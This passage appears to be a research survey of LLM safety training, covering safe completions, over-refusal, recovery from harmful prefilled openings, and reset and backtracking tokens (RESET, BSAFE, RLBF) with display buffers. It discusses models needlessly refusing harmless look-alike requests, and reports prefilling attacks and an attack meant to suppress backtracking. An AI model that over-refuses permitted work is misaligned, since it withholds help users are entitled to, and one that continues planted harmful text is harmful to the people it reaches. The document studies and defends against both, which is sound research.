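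g̃ₛ = gₛ − [min(0, gₛ · gᵣ) / ‖gᵣ‖²] gᵣ

When the gradients do not conflict, the minimum is 0 and the safety gradient is unchanged. Sun and colleagues say this effectively eliminates the safety tax. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell only slightly, from 65.5 before training to 64.8 after. But its score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench fell noticeably, from 39.8 to 33.7. The mathematical guarantee covers only first-order effects, which dominate when each training step is very small.

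### Whether to grade the reasoning

OpenAI's reward models take only the prompt and the final answer as input. Sun and colleagues also grade the chain of thought, and mark it down if it explores specific materials or steps that could cause harm. This matters because a model can reveal dangerous details in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. When they trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, its score for safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and its score for safe reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%.

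*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) takes almost the opposite view, arguing that a model which suppresses all risky reasoning may refuse even when a safe and useful answer exists. Its method rewards the model for exploring risky interpretations in its chain of thought and then recovering with a safe answer. The rewards apply to separate segments of the reasoning, so training can credit both the exploration and the recovery. The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, achieved the best balance between safety and over-refusal among a range of open models of its class and size.

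Whether exploration is worth the risk depends partly on who can read the reasoning and whether the model can recover once that reasoning becomes unsafe. OpenAI shows users at most a summary, so a dangerous thought that never reaches the answer does less harm in its models than in an open model that displays all its reasoning. The small reasoning models tested in *Self-ReSET* seldom recovered from unsafe reasoning, which suggests that encouraging exploration without also training recovery would be a mistake.

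### How the wording of examples causes over-refusal

The form of fine-tuning examples also affects how often a model refuses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split typical refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned four base models on different arrangements of these parts, using 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones each time.

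The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the wording mattered. The look-alikes are harmless questions that use alarming words.

| Form of the safety examples | Harmless look-alikes answered | Harmful requests answered, in two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then rationale | 40% | 2% and 2% |
| Refusal statement only | 46% | 3% and 2% |
| Rationale, then refusal statement | 56% | 2% and 4% |
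| Rationale only | 65% | 2% and 6% |
| Rationale only, naming the requested act | 75% | 4% and 5% |

Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals teach a model to react to superficial cues. If every safety example begins with the same apology, the model can learn to apologize whenever it sees a phrase like "blow up". A rationale that explains why destroying a house is dangerous is harder to reuse for a question about blowing up a balloon. This conclusion fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. But Kim and Kim's work also suggests that a model can be fairly safe without starting with a refusal. On four sets of adversarial prompts, Llama gave harmful answers 20% of the time after training on rationales alone and 21% after training on full refusals.

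Kim and Kim tested small models with very little safety training, so the effect may be weaker in a commercial model. Still, OpenAI has reason to examine its own training examples. In the published example about the stolen earbuds, the response declines first and then explains why. That order produced the most over-refusal in Kim and Kim's tests. OpenAI's training also includes partial answers and a reinforcement-learning stage that rewards helpfulness, and either could counteract the problem.

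Without the refusal statement, a model responds to a harmful request with only a rationale and may never tell the user that it is declining. Putting the statement at the end would solve this and still cause fewer needless refusals than putting it first.

### Safe completions since GPT-5

OpenAI used safe-completion training in all the GPT-5 models, including the faster ones that do not reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) credits the method with significant safety gains for one of these faster models, gpt-5-main, over GPT-4o on violent and non-violent illicit requests. But gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the latter failures to be of low severity. As with o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the models differ in too many ways to attribute either change to the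 training method with confidence. Four months later, the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same.

The balance between safety and over-refusal was still moving in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares the new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5.5 on biology prompts:

| Biology prompts | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
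| Severe risk: answers that were not unsafe | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Dual-use: answers that were not unsafe | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Benign: answers that were not over-refusals | 91.7% | 98.9% |

OpenAI acknowledges that the meaningful reduction in over-refusal came with a slight loss of safety. Both scores are for the model alone. OpenAI's products also use separate monitors that can block an unsafe answer.

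OpenAI still uses the term "safe completion" in the GPT-6 generation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section called "Safe Completions" and uses the "safe completion rate" as its main measure on difficult prompts. Astra matched or exceeded GPT-5.6 Sol across all the safety evaluations. It was also safer than its predecessors on harmful requests and more helpful on legitimate ones, with fewer needless refusals and judgmental caveats. The evaluations now extend to agents, where the model's actions must be safe as well as its final response.

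The safe completion rate measures whether the response and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. A bare refusal would pass, as it would have under the "not unsafe" measure in the GPT-5.6 card, so these results are weaker evidence of partial help than the name suggests. The rate also doesn't show whether OpenAI still trains its models with the product of helpfulness and safety.

OpenAI also considered more than the output when it trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This extends the reasoning behind the exception for users who declare a harmful plan, since a flag also raises the estimated chance of misuse. But a flag, unlike a declared plan, does not appear in the conversation. A legitimate researcher could be flagged without knowing it and receive a refusal where another user would get a safe completion.

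## Discarding an unsafe beginning and starting again

Safe-completion training tries to stop a model from writing unsafe text. It will sometimes fail, so researchers also train models to recover from an unsafe beginning. The model can leave the unsafe text in place and continue safely, or delete it and start again.

### Learning to turn back

Turning away requires only new training examples. Qi and colleagues, who showed that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, built 256 "safety recovery examples". Each contains a harmful instruction x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Half the time, the model sees only the instruction and learns to refuse as usual. Otherwise it also sees the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k chosen at random from 1 to 100, and learns to continue with the refusal. The loss, which training tries to minimize, is

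−log p(r | x, h₁…hₖ)

Only the refusal counts towards the training loss. The harmful tokens serve as input, so the model learns what to write after them without learning to write them.

These examples read strangely because a set of instructions breaks off and "I cannot fulfill your request" follows without any transition. To preserve the model's other behaviour, Qi and colleagues gave the recovery examples a weight of 0.2 and gave the remaining 0.8 to harmless instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers.

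When a response began with five harmful tokens, the retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1% before retraining. With 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. General ability declined slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

These tests stayed within the 100 tokens that the training covered. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested longer harmful beginnings in *Any-Depth Alignment*. After 500 harmful tokens, a Gemma-2-9B model with recovery training refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Without that training, the model almost never refused. Fine-tuning the recovery-trained model on harmless instructions for only 50 steps cut its refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

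Qi and colleagues had found that recovery training made Llama-2 more resistant to harmless fine-tuning than the original model. Both results can be true, because a model can keep its protection longer than a weak baseline and still lose it quickly. A developer who fine-tunes a model after recovery training should probably test recovery again.

### Rewarding early correction

A refusal is worth less if it comes after most of the harmful answer. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Course-Correction*, therefore trained models to prefer early corrections. They took harmful answers to 50,000 requests and cut each one at punctuation marks roughly one, two, three and four fifths of the way through. At each cut they added a phrase such as "However, I cannot provide" and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write the rest. With a fully safe answer and the uncorrected harmful one, this gave six responses per request,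 which they ranked as follows:

safe throughout > corrected after 1/5 > after 2/5 > after 3/5 > after 4/5 > never corrected

The dataset contains 750,000 comparisons, with 15 pairs from each set of six responses. Xu and colleagues used it to train two models with DPO. They then had the models continue harmful answers of 10 to 80 tokens, sampled up to 32 tokens per continuation, and asked GPT-4o whether each one corrected course. Training raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's average correction rate from 61.6% to 83.5%. Qwen2-7B, which started higher, improved only from 85.5% to 86.9%.

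Before any such training, the ten models tested corrected themselves in 10.3% to 96.3% of cases. Size did not reliably predict this rate. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 corrected itself in only 18.2% of cases, far less often than the 7-billion-parameter version.

Some of these corrections came too late to help. In one example, a model explained how to steal fuel from a car and then added that doing so is illegal. As the harmful opening grew longer, a smaller share of the corrections came before the model finished the harmful answer.

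The trained models' sample responses also end in stock refusals. When asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law, Llama agreed to help and then wrote that it could not fulfil the request. In a better example from the synthetic training data, the user asks how to live in someone's house without their knowledge, and the corrected answer goes on to suggest shelters and organizations that provide temporary housing. A correction can therefore end by redirecting the user instead of only refusing. But the ranking depends only on when the correction comes, so it does not favor endings like this one.

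### Recovering during the chain of thought

Leaving unsafe text in place does less harm when it is part of reasoning that the user never sees. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to overrule flawed reasoning. They began the model's chain of thought with a passage from another model, which was unsafe if the request was harmful and leaned towards refusal if it was harmless. The model could earn a high reward only by changing direction.

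In an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, adding flawed openings to reinforcement learning raised the share of safe answers after an unsafe opening to 98.7%, compared with 79.2% for the same training without them. The model also became less prone to over-refusal: its helpfulness score on harmless but risky-looking requests was 91.9, up from 78.0. Recovery examples that contain only harmful requests cannot teach a model to abandon a needless refusal.

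The model did worse when every harmful training prompt came with a flawed opening than when half of them did, apparently because it got no practice at starting safely. It also did worse with openings that contained safe reasoning than with no openings at all. Peng and colleagues think safe openings let the model earn its reward by following the reasoning it had been given, without learning to correct anything.

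*Self-ReSET* trains a model on its own mistakes, since another model's mistakes may differ. A separate guard model checks the reasoning token by token. When it detects a problem, the software stores the reasoning up to and including the first unsafe token. Later training resumes from these stored openings. New openings replace the oldest ones, so the examples keep up with the model's changing mistakes.

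After training with *Self-ReSET*, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers to 95.1% of one set of adversarial prompts, compared with 80.2% after training with the method of Peng and colleagues. Recovering from gradual shifts towards unsafe reasoning remained difficult. When tested on this, two models derived from DeepSeek-R1 recovered in only 23.5% and 37% of cases, although other methods did much worse. Despite its name, *Self-ReSET* deletes nothing when the model is in use. It also gives the full reward to any safe answer to a harmful prompt, so a bare refusal gets the same reward as a safe completion.

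### Prompting a recovery without retraining

Some models can recover without new training if something interrupts them. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a safety model scores the reasoning of models that handle text and images. When the score fell too low, the system inserted the phrase "Wait, think safely". Doing this within the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough to make the response safe. In one model it cut the attack success rate, the share of adversarial test prompts that yield an unsafe response, from 63.3% to 5.7%.

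Zhang, Estornell and colleagues use an even smaller interruption, the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Refusals normally come straight after this marker, and inserting it again partway through an answer tends to trigger one. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, their system makes a temporary copy of the answer, adds the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the model refuses, the system returns the refusal and stops. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original answer.

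This raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate after 500 harmful tokens from almost zero to between 79% and 94%. A second version skips the extra writing and uses a simple classifier to read the model's internal state at the marker. It caught at least 99.7% of the harmful answers in the same tests and wrongly stopped 0.4% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. The model therefore seems to retain information about the harm even while it writes harmful text.

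Both versions end in a refusal or a halt rather than a safe completion. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also acknowledge that some harmful tokens may get out before the system intervenes.

### Deleting the draft

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to keep unsafe text out of the final answer. In backtracking, a model flags unsafe text it has just written so that the software can remove and replace it. In this paper's version, the model writes a special token, RESET, and then a new answer, and the software returns only what follows the token.

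A reset removes the draft from what the user receives, but the draft stays in the input while the model writes the new answer. Zhang, Chi and colleagues suggest that this can help the model write something safer. Answers after a reset were almost always safe, so one reset per answer was enough.

Training starts from prompts that have both a safe and an unsafe response. The model should reset as soon as a response becomes unsafe, but it needs enough text to recognize the danger. Zhang, Chi and colleagues therefore try random cut points in the unsafe response until a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judges the text before the cut to be unsafe. Qi and colleagues also cut at random, but their cuts could leave an opening of only two or three harmless words.

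If x is the prompt, u the unsafe opening and s the safe response, supervised fine-tuning minimizes

−log p(RESET, s | x, u) − log p(s | x)

The left-hand term trains the model to reset after an unsafe opening, and the right-hand term trains it to give the safe response directly. As in recovery training, the loss excludes the unsafe opening, because including it would make the model more likely to write it.

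DPO then teaches the model when to reset and when to carry on. In the harmless example of the household assistant that must not spoil a surprise, the child has asked how to find out what is in a wrapped present.

| Opening | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Peel back the tape at one end RESET I'd like to keep the present a surprise, but you could give your family a list of things you'd enjoy. | Peel back the tape at one end and slide the box out. |
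| Safe | I'd like to keep the present a surprise, but you could give your family a list of things you'd enjoy. | I'd like to keep the present RESET Peel back the tape at one end and slide the box out. |

The two responses in each row begin with the same words. DPO compares the probabilities of whole responses, so the shared opening cancels out:

[p(opening) × p(preferred ending | opening)] / [p(opening) × p(rejected ending | opening)]

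Each pair therefore trains the model only on what to do after the opening.

The pairs don't teach the model that replacing one safe answer with another wastes time, because in the safe row the rejected response resets and then becomes unsafe. Zhang, Chi and colleagues mention that pairs covering this case are possible but did not test them.

### How much resetting helps

Zhang, Chi and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B so that earlier safety training would not affect the comparison. About 90% of the training data concerned general helpfulness. They trained the baseline models on the same data without resets. They then used Llama Guard 2 to judge the answers to 1,033 prompts from four safety benchmarks.

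| Model and training | Unsafe answers, baseline | Unsafe answers, with resets | Prompts on which the model reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning only | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning and DPO | 5.2% | 1.5% | 49.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning only | 10.6% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning and DPO | 10.8% | 6.1% | 60.6% |

Fine-tuning alone did little because the models hardly ever reset. Llama reset on about two of 1,033 prompts, too few to explain even its small improvement. After DPO, Llama's unsafe answers fell from about 54 to 15 and Gemma's from about 112 to 63. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, Llama scored 7.12 with resets and 6.68 without, while Gemma scored 4.96 with resets and 5.20 without.

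One weakness of the experiment is that Llama Guard 2 selected the training responses, chose the unsafe openings and graded the results. The baseline models also learned from responses it had selected, but only the resetting models learned at what point in an answer it classifies the text as unsafe. The measured improvement might have been smaller with a different grader.

In these tests, the models always chose the most likely next token. When Zhang, Chi and colleagues let them sample less likely ones, bad starts presumably became more common, and the advantage of resetting grew. The Llama baseline's unsafe rate rose to 14.4%, while the resetting version's rose only to 2.8%. Over ten attempts at each prompt, the baseline gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of prompts and the resetting model to 16%. Resetting also lowered the success rate of all four kinds of adversarial attack they tried,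 although the most effective still worked 37% of the time against Llama and 60% against Gemma.

### What resetting costs

On the safety prompts, users of the Llama model would wait about one second longer on average for the first token of the final answer. The system's output of useful tokens fell by about 12%. On ordinary requests, the models reset so rarely that output was practically unchanged.

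The delay could be longer in practice. If a chatbot displays text as the model writes it, users could read a draft before the model deletes it. To prevent this, the developer would have to hold the text back until a reset was unlikely or the answer was complete.

Many resets were also unnecessary. Llama reset on half of the safety prompts, but the baseline gave unsafe answers to only about 5% of them. If the two models' first drafts were equally safe, only about one reset in ten was needed. In one example, the draft had already refused before the model reset and refused again more formally. Even the reset that Zhang, Chi and colleagues present as correct is debatable, because the draft had declined to write a tutorial on fake news and suggested that the user try instead.

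Developers can make resets rarer by adding a negative number b, called a bias, to the RESET token's raw score before the model converts its scores into probabilities. This multiplies the odds of a reset by eᵇ, so a bias of −5 divides them by about 150. At that setting, most of the overhead disappeared and the model stayed about as safe.

A bias of −20 doubled the rate of unsafe answers to roughly 3%, still below the baseline's 5.2%. Such a bias divides the odds of a reset by nearly 500 million, so part of the improvement over the baseline probably came from safer first drafts, unless the model was extremely certain about some of its resets.

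### What the model writes after a reset

Zhang, Chi and colleagues do not report how often a reset leads to a refusal, but their examples suggest that it usually does. Of three full examples from the trained Llama model, two end in refusals. One refusal encourages the user to think critically and check sources, and the other offers to discuss the issue. In the third example, the user wants a manifesto calling for violence, and the model resets after "Sure," then asks what the user wants and why, "in a non-violent way". This question leaves room for a useful answer later, but it isn't a safe completion. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) also describes reset methods as training a model to produce the reset token followed by refusal text.

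The MT-Bench scores cannot show how useful the answers after a reset are, because the models almost never reset on ordinary questions. On the safety prompts, the classifier checked only whether answers were safe, so a one-line apology would pass.

The method does not require a refusal. The model learns what to write after a reset from the safe responses in its training pairs, so a developer could use safe completions there, much as the birthday example uses an alternative suggestion. The discarded draft might then show the model what to leave out, but it might also make the task harder, because the dangerous details would still be in the model's input while it wrote about the same subject.

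Even with better training pairs, a reset discards the whole draft. If an answer about car theft gives three sentences of permitted overview and then starts to explain how to defeat a lock, the model loses the overview too and has to write it again. Removing only the unsafe passage would avoid this, but the model would have to identify where that passage begins.

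## Cutting out an unsafe passage and continuing

A reset wastes the most work when a long answer goes wrong near the end. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens of useful code and then adds one offensive comment. Deleting only the comment would take almost no time. After a reset, the model has to write the program again, which takes 40 seconds at 25 tokens a second and may introduce new mistakes.

Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, use a similar example to argue for correcting only the faulty passage. They point out that many violations have nothing to do with harmful requests, since a model can write something sexist or abusive in reply to an ordinary question. A refusal makes no sense in that case, because the user did nothing wrong and most of the answer is good.

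### Copying the passage and replacing it

A model trained with BSAFE, short for "backtracking for safety", corrects itself as it writes. It writes a special token that names the type of violation, copies the faulty passage word for word, writes another special token, and then writes a replacement. It then continues the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how a good leader operates and the answer assumes that the leader is a man. The correction changes "He is smart and confident" to "They are smart and confident" and leaves the rest unchanged.

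Each type of violation has its own token, so a developer can make corrections for one type more or less likely by adding a bias to its token's score, as with the RESET token. For example, Sel and colleagues suggest that a medical researcher might want to turn off a rule against giving medical information.

They trained their models on 128,000 questions and answers written by Google's Gemma2 27B. The answers start well, then turn harmful, and come with safe replacements. They then tested Gemma2 9B on 100 helpful answers that had just begun to turn toxic. The ordinary model continued harmfully in 52% of cases and the BSAFE model in 9%.

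A model trained with what Sel and colleagues call resetting did so in 45% of cases, but this comparison probably favors BSAFE because the test answers have the same form as BSAFE's training data. Sel and colleagues also attribute the resetting baseline to Qi and colleagues, whose method leaves the unsafe text in place and turns to a refusal, so the result may be weak evidence about models that use a RESET token.

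Copying makes the model write the harmful passage twice, and training rewards it for doing so, though only after a warning token. Recovery training and resetting avoid rewarding harmful text by leaving it out of the loss.

The copy may also be wrong. In *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a similar format to repair insecure code. When they let the model copy freely, 36 of 355 copies matched nothing in the program. To prevent this, they block, at each step, any token that would make the copy differ from the existing code.

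### Deleting a number of tokens

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (RLBF), a later paper by several of the BSAFE researchers, replaces the copy with a token count. The model writes a token for the type of violation, then a command to delete the last X tokens, and continues from the point before the deleted passage.

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of an old phone. Counting each word and punctuation mark as one token, the model might write this:

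| Part of the stream | Text | Tokens | In the user's final answer | In the model's context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good opening | First back up your photos and contacts. Then sign out of your accounts, restore the phone to its factory settings and take out the SIM card. If it still works, a charity may want it. | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Bad advice | Otherwise throw the phone and its battery in your household trash. | 12 | No | Yes |
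| Command | Public safety; delete the last 12 tokens | 2 | No | Yes |
| Continuation | Otherwise take it to an electronics recycling point, because a damaged battery can catch fire. | 17 | Yes | Yes |

The user gets 57 tokens that read as a single answer. The model has written 71 tokens, and all of them stay in its context. In BSAFE's format it would have written 83, because it would also have copied the 12 bad tokens.

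When the researchers replayed RLBF's corrections in BSAFE's shorter format, they saved an average of 79.1 tokens per response that needed correcting. The copy accounts for most of this difference, so RLBF probably deletes nearly 80 tokens in a typical corrected response, much more than in the phone example.

Relying on a number also creates a risk that the model will miscount the tokens. In the example, deleting only 11 would leave the user with a stray "Otherwise", and deleting 13 would remove the full stop from the sentence before. Miscounting is presumably more likely with longer passages, but the paper gives no figures for it.

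### What the model still remembers

As with a reset, RLBF's software edits only the text the user sees. The bad advice about the battery stays in the model's context, where it could mislead the model or show it what to avoid.

*Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) offers some evidence that keeping the mistake in the context can work. In general text editing, correct repairs made clean text more likely afterwards, even though the original passage stayed there along with the edit.

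In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed the most recent tokens from both the pending text and the model's internal state when a separate safety model flagged the response. The model then continued as if it had never written those tokens.

Deleting the flagged text and letting the model try again did little by itself. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful responses to 12.3% of the test prompts without any intervention, and to 10.1% with this method. This is not very surprising, since the model was continuing the same opening with the same probabilities.

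The rate fell to 4.5% when the system showed the model its earlier response and asked for a short self-criticism, which then became the start of the new text. Information about what had gone wrong seems to have helped, which supports RLBF's design. But the self-criticism stays in the answer, so the user may read something like "oh I'm sorry, I just realized" halfway through a paragraph.

A developer also has to decide whether to give the model the edited answer or the full stream, including the deleted passage, when the user sends another message. After Anthropic's classifiers stop a response partway, developers must remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals will continue.

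### Holding text back until it is safe to show

Like a reset, a deletion comes too late if the user has already read the text. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's app would start to type out information about the Tiananmen Square massacre, then delete the answer and replace it with a stock apology. This was political censorship, not a safety measure, but users could likewise read some of the text before it was deleted.

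To prevent this, software can hold the most recent tokens in a display buffer. A violation stays completely hidden only if

buffer length ≥ length of the violation + number of tokens written before the system notices it

In the phone example, a buffer of 12 tokens is enough if the model detects the problem immediately. With a buffer of 10, the user would already have seen "Otherwise throw". If the model wrote another 30 tokens before detecting the problem, the buffer would need to hold 42. The model would also have to delete all 42, because the command can only remove text from the end.

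The time savings reported for RLBF imply that a hosted model writes about 25 tokens a second. At that speed, a buffer of 50 tokens delays the start of the display by two seconds. After that, the text appears as fast as the model writes it, except for a short pause after each deletion while the buffer refills. In the phone example, this pause is about half a second.

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* describes a small buffer as sufficient for nearly real-time correction, which may be optimistic. If the model deletes nearly 80 tokens at once, a 50-token buffer would still show users the beginning of the passage. An 80-token buffer would delay the display by more than three seconds and still be too short for longer deletions. The paper does not test how often a buffer of a given size would hide the whole violation.

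Hu and colleagues measured the trade-off in their own system. Increasing the buffer from 20 to 60 tokens cut the rate of harmful responses to about 1%, but raised the average wait, including pauses for corrections, to 120 tokens, or nearly five seconds at the same speed. Keeping a 20-token buffer and allowing more attempts worked less well, with the rate levelling off at around 4.5%. If a short buffer doesn't reach back to where the response started to go wrong, every new attempt begins from the same bad opening. Both approaches also lowered the quality of responses somewhat.

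How much a developer should sacrifice for a longer buffer depends on the type of violation. A longer buffer is more important for dangerous procedures than for insults, because a user who glimpses the missing detail of a procedure has what they need, while a glimpsed insult is only unpleasant. The insecure code that Yang, Wei and colleagues studied hardly needs a buffer. Their software displays the code immediately and changes it later, which is acceptable because the danger comes from running the code, not reading it.

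Commercial services give developers a similar choice between speed and safety. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Amazon by default scans each chunk of text before the user receives it. In the faster mode, the user gets the text immediately, and the filter can block only text that comes after it has found a problem.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees that its faster filter will report a violation within about 1,000 characters, and advises developers to redact text already on the screen. Buffering 1,000 characters, roughly 250 tokens of English, would delay the text by about ten seconds, leaving little reason to choose the faster filter.

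If OpenAI suspects that a user is violating its policies, it can hold back the entire response while it is checked, and the user sees none of it if it fails. These services block or withhold unsafe text, and their documentation does not describe repairing a passage and continuing.

### Training on mistakes inserted into good answers

BSAFE did not appear to harm a model's general abilities. Gemma2 9B solved 66.4% of a set of mathematical word problems before the training and 66.6% after. But *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* reports that BSAFE's training data made ordinary conversation much worse. When Google's Gemini 2.0 compared chat responses, a model trained on such data won 28.2% of the time against a standard model. The generated questions and answers tended to be generic and of lower quality.

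The researchers therefore developed a better way of producing the data, which they call BSAFE+:

1. The model that they want to train writes a good answer to a user's question.
2. Another model inserts a violation at a random point, in a way that fits the surrounding text.
3. The length of the violation determines how many tokens the model should delete.
4. The rest of the original answer becomes the correct continuation.

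The prompt for inserting violations asks for subtle ones, since obvious ones would be too easy to detect. For example, an answer about a new vaccine might move from its proven effectiveness to unfounded doubts about its safety. With 300,000 of these examples, supervised fine-tuning minimizes

−log p(category, delete X, rest of the good answer | request, good opening, violation)

The paper's formula omits the violation from the input, presumably by mistake, because a model can hardly learn to recognize a passage that is missing from its input. A model trained on the new data won 49.4% of its comparisons with the standard model, so the loss of quality had almost disappeared.

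Later fine-tuning could still destroy the model's ability to correct itself, as it did with recovery training. To guard against this in BSAFE models, Sel and colleagues propose changing the fine-tuning wherever the original model gives the backtracking tokens a combined probability above 1%. At those points, the training preserves the tokens' probabilities instead of teaching the model the next word.

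A BSAFE model was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, and its responses were then started with harmful text. On a benchmark of 300 harmful instructions, it continued harmfully 7.7% of the time, compared with 80.3% with a safeguard that protected only the first few tokens.

### Rewarding a successful correction

Like *Self-ReSET*, RLBF trains a model on its own mistakes. In a reinforcement learning stage, the model writes answers and a critic, another language model, checks them for violations. The reward depends on whether the model needed to delete anything and on what it wrote afterwards.

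| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Leaves a violation in the answer without deleting anything | −1 |
| Deletes a passage that contained no violation | −0.5 |
| Deletes a violation and continues with something safe, coherent and useful | +1 |
| Deletes a violation but continues with something unsafe, incoherent or useless | −0.2 |

These numbers determine how likely a violation must be before the model should delete a passage. Let p be the probability that the passage contains a violation, and suppose that the rest of the answer is safe and every correction succeeds. Deleting the passage earns an average of p − 0.5(1 − p), and keeping it earns (1 − p) − p, so deleting is better if p is above 3/7, or about 43%. If every correction failed, the threshold would rise to about 65%. A developer who wanted fewer needless deletions could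 increase the 0.5 penalty.

The model earns the same reward for correcting a violation as for avoiding it. Training still creates some incentive to avoid violations, because a correction can fail, but that incentive is small if the model corrects itself reliably. This makes the display buffer more important.

The penalty for a failed correction is also surprisingly small. A model loses only 0.2 points if it deletes one violation and then writes another, but a full point if it leaves the first in place. The user receives an unsafe answer either way. The difference does encourage the model to attempt a correction, which may be useful early in training, when most attempts fail.

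### How much the training helps

The researchers tested five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They used harmful queries from LMSYS, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and a separate test that plants harmful text in the middle of an answer. The table shows the range of attack success rates across the five models.

| Training | Harmful LMSYS queries | Harmful text planted mid-answer |
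|---|---|---|
| Starting models, with ordinary instruction training | 24–28% | 68–81% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 22–25% | 61–72% |
| BSAFE+ (supervised fine-tuning only) | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| RLBF (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) | 1–2% | 3–7% |

Supervised fine-tuning was enough for the planted text, which closely resembles the BSAFE+ training examples. Reinforcement learning made no clear difference there. It helped much more with the harmful queries, where the whole answer may be unsafe, with no good text to return to. The model could only have learned to handle these cases by practising on its own responses.

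The format of the command also affected the attack success rate. With the same training data, fine-tuned models that copied and replaced the passage had rates of 17% to 22% on the harmful queries, compared with 14% to 17% for models that deleted it by number.

The researchers also blocked the backtracking tokens in a trained RLBF model to see how much it relied on them. Attack success on the harmful queries rose from 1% to 18%. The starting model's rate was 24%, so RLBF had made the first drafts only somewhat safer, and most of the improvement came from correcting them. Blocking the tokens only in the middle of a response raised the rate to 7%. Correcting a response partway through therefore helps, but corrections elsewhere, presumably mostly near the start, help more.

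RLBF does not seem to need an especially good critic. The main critic identified about 98% of the violations in a set of 100 examples. With a weaker critic that scored 82%, the trained models still had attack success rates of only 2% to 4% on the harmful queries. However, all 100 examples seem to have contained violations, so these scores do not measure how often either critic flags harmless text.

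RLBF also protected the model against an attack designed to stop it from writing the backtracking command. This attack succeeded 4.7% and 4.3% of the time on two benchmarks, the same rates as the ordinary version.

General ability barely changed in the two models tested, whose scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics moved by no more than 0.3 percentage points. Such benchmarks can miss a decline in chat quality, since BSAFE also left mathematics scores intact while its data made chat responses much worse. The researchers compared chat responses for the BSAFE+ data but do not report the same comparison after reinforcement learning.

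### Whether the corrected answers are useful

The main reason to delete a passage instead of starting again is to keep the useful part of an answer. In RLBF's training, a correction has to be useful to earn the full reward, and the critic is instructed to be helpful instead of simply refusing when the user's request is fine. But a one-line refusal would pass the safety tests, as it would have passed those used for resetting.

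The researchers did not measure whether corrected answers to risky requests are more useful than refusals. Many of RLBF's corrections may be refusals. Most of its benefit on the harmful queries remained when it could not backtrack in the middle of a response, and a correction near the start can preserve little useful text. Corrections to ordinary answers, like the one about the old phone, are more likely to preserve useful text.

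The paper also gives no rate for needless deletions, and models that can revise their text may do so for reasons other than safety. Yang, Wei and colleagues found that their model revised its output on 19% of security-related coding prompts but only once in an ordinary coding test. When they inspected 40 of the revised programs, about a third of the revisions had nothing to do with security. *Reviser* (2026) trained models to delete tokens in general writing, and 93% to 97% of their outputs contained at least one deletion. Much of this was minor tidying, which wastes time but does little harm. A safety model that deleted sound advice would do more harm, and the user would not know that anything was missing.

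Developers could make useful corrections more likely by applying the BSAFE+ procedure to safe completions. They could start with a permitted overview of how car thieves work, insert a passage about defeating a particular lock, and train the model to delete it and return to the overview. Human reviewers could then compare the corrected answers with refusals to the same requests, and check whether the overview still reveals too much without the lock passage.

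## Steering the model's internal state while it writes

Activation steering adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state during generation. It is meant to prevent unsafe passages, whereas deletion removes them after the model has written them. Steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so a developer can apply it to selected requests. But it requires access to the internal state, so outside researchers can test it only on models with downloadable weights.

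### Finding a direction and adding it

A language model processes text in a series of layers, usually a few dozen. After each layer, every token has an internal state, a list of thousands of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Some traits of a response, including whether it is a refusal, correspond roughly to directions in the space of these lists.

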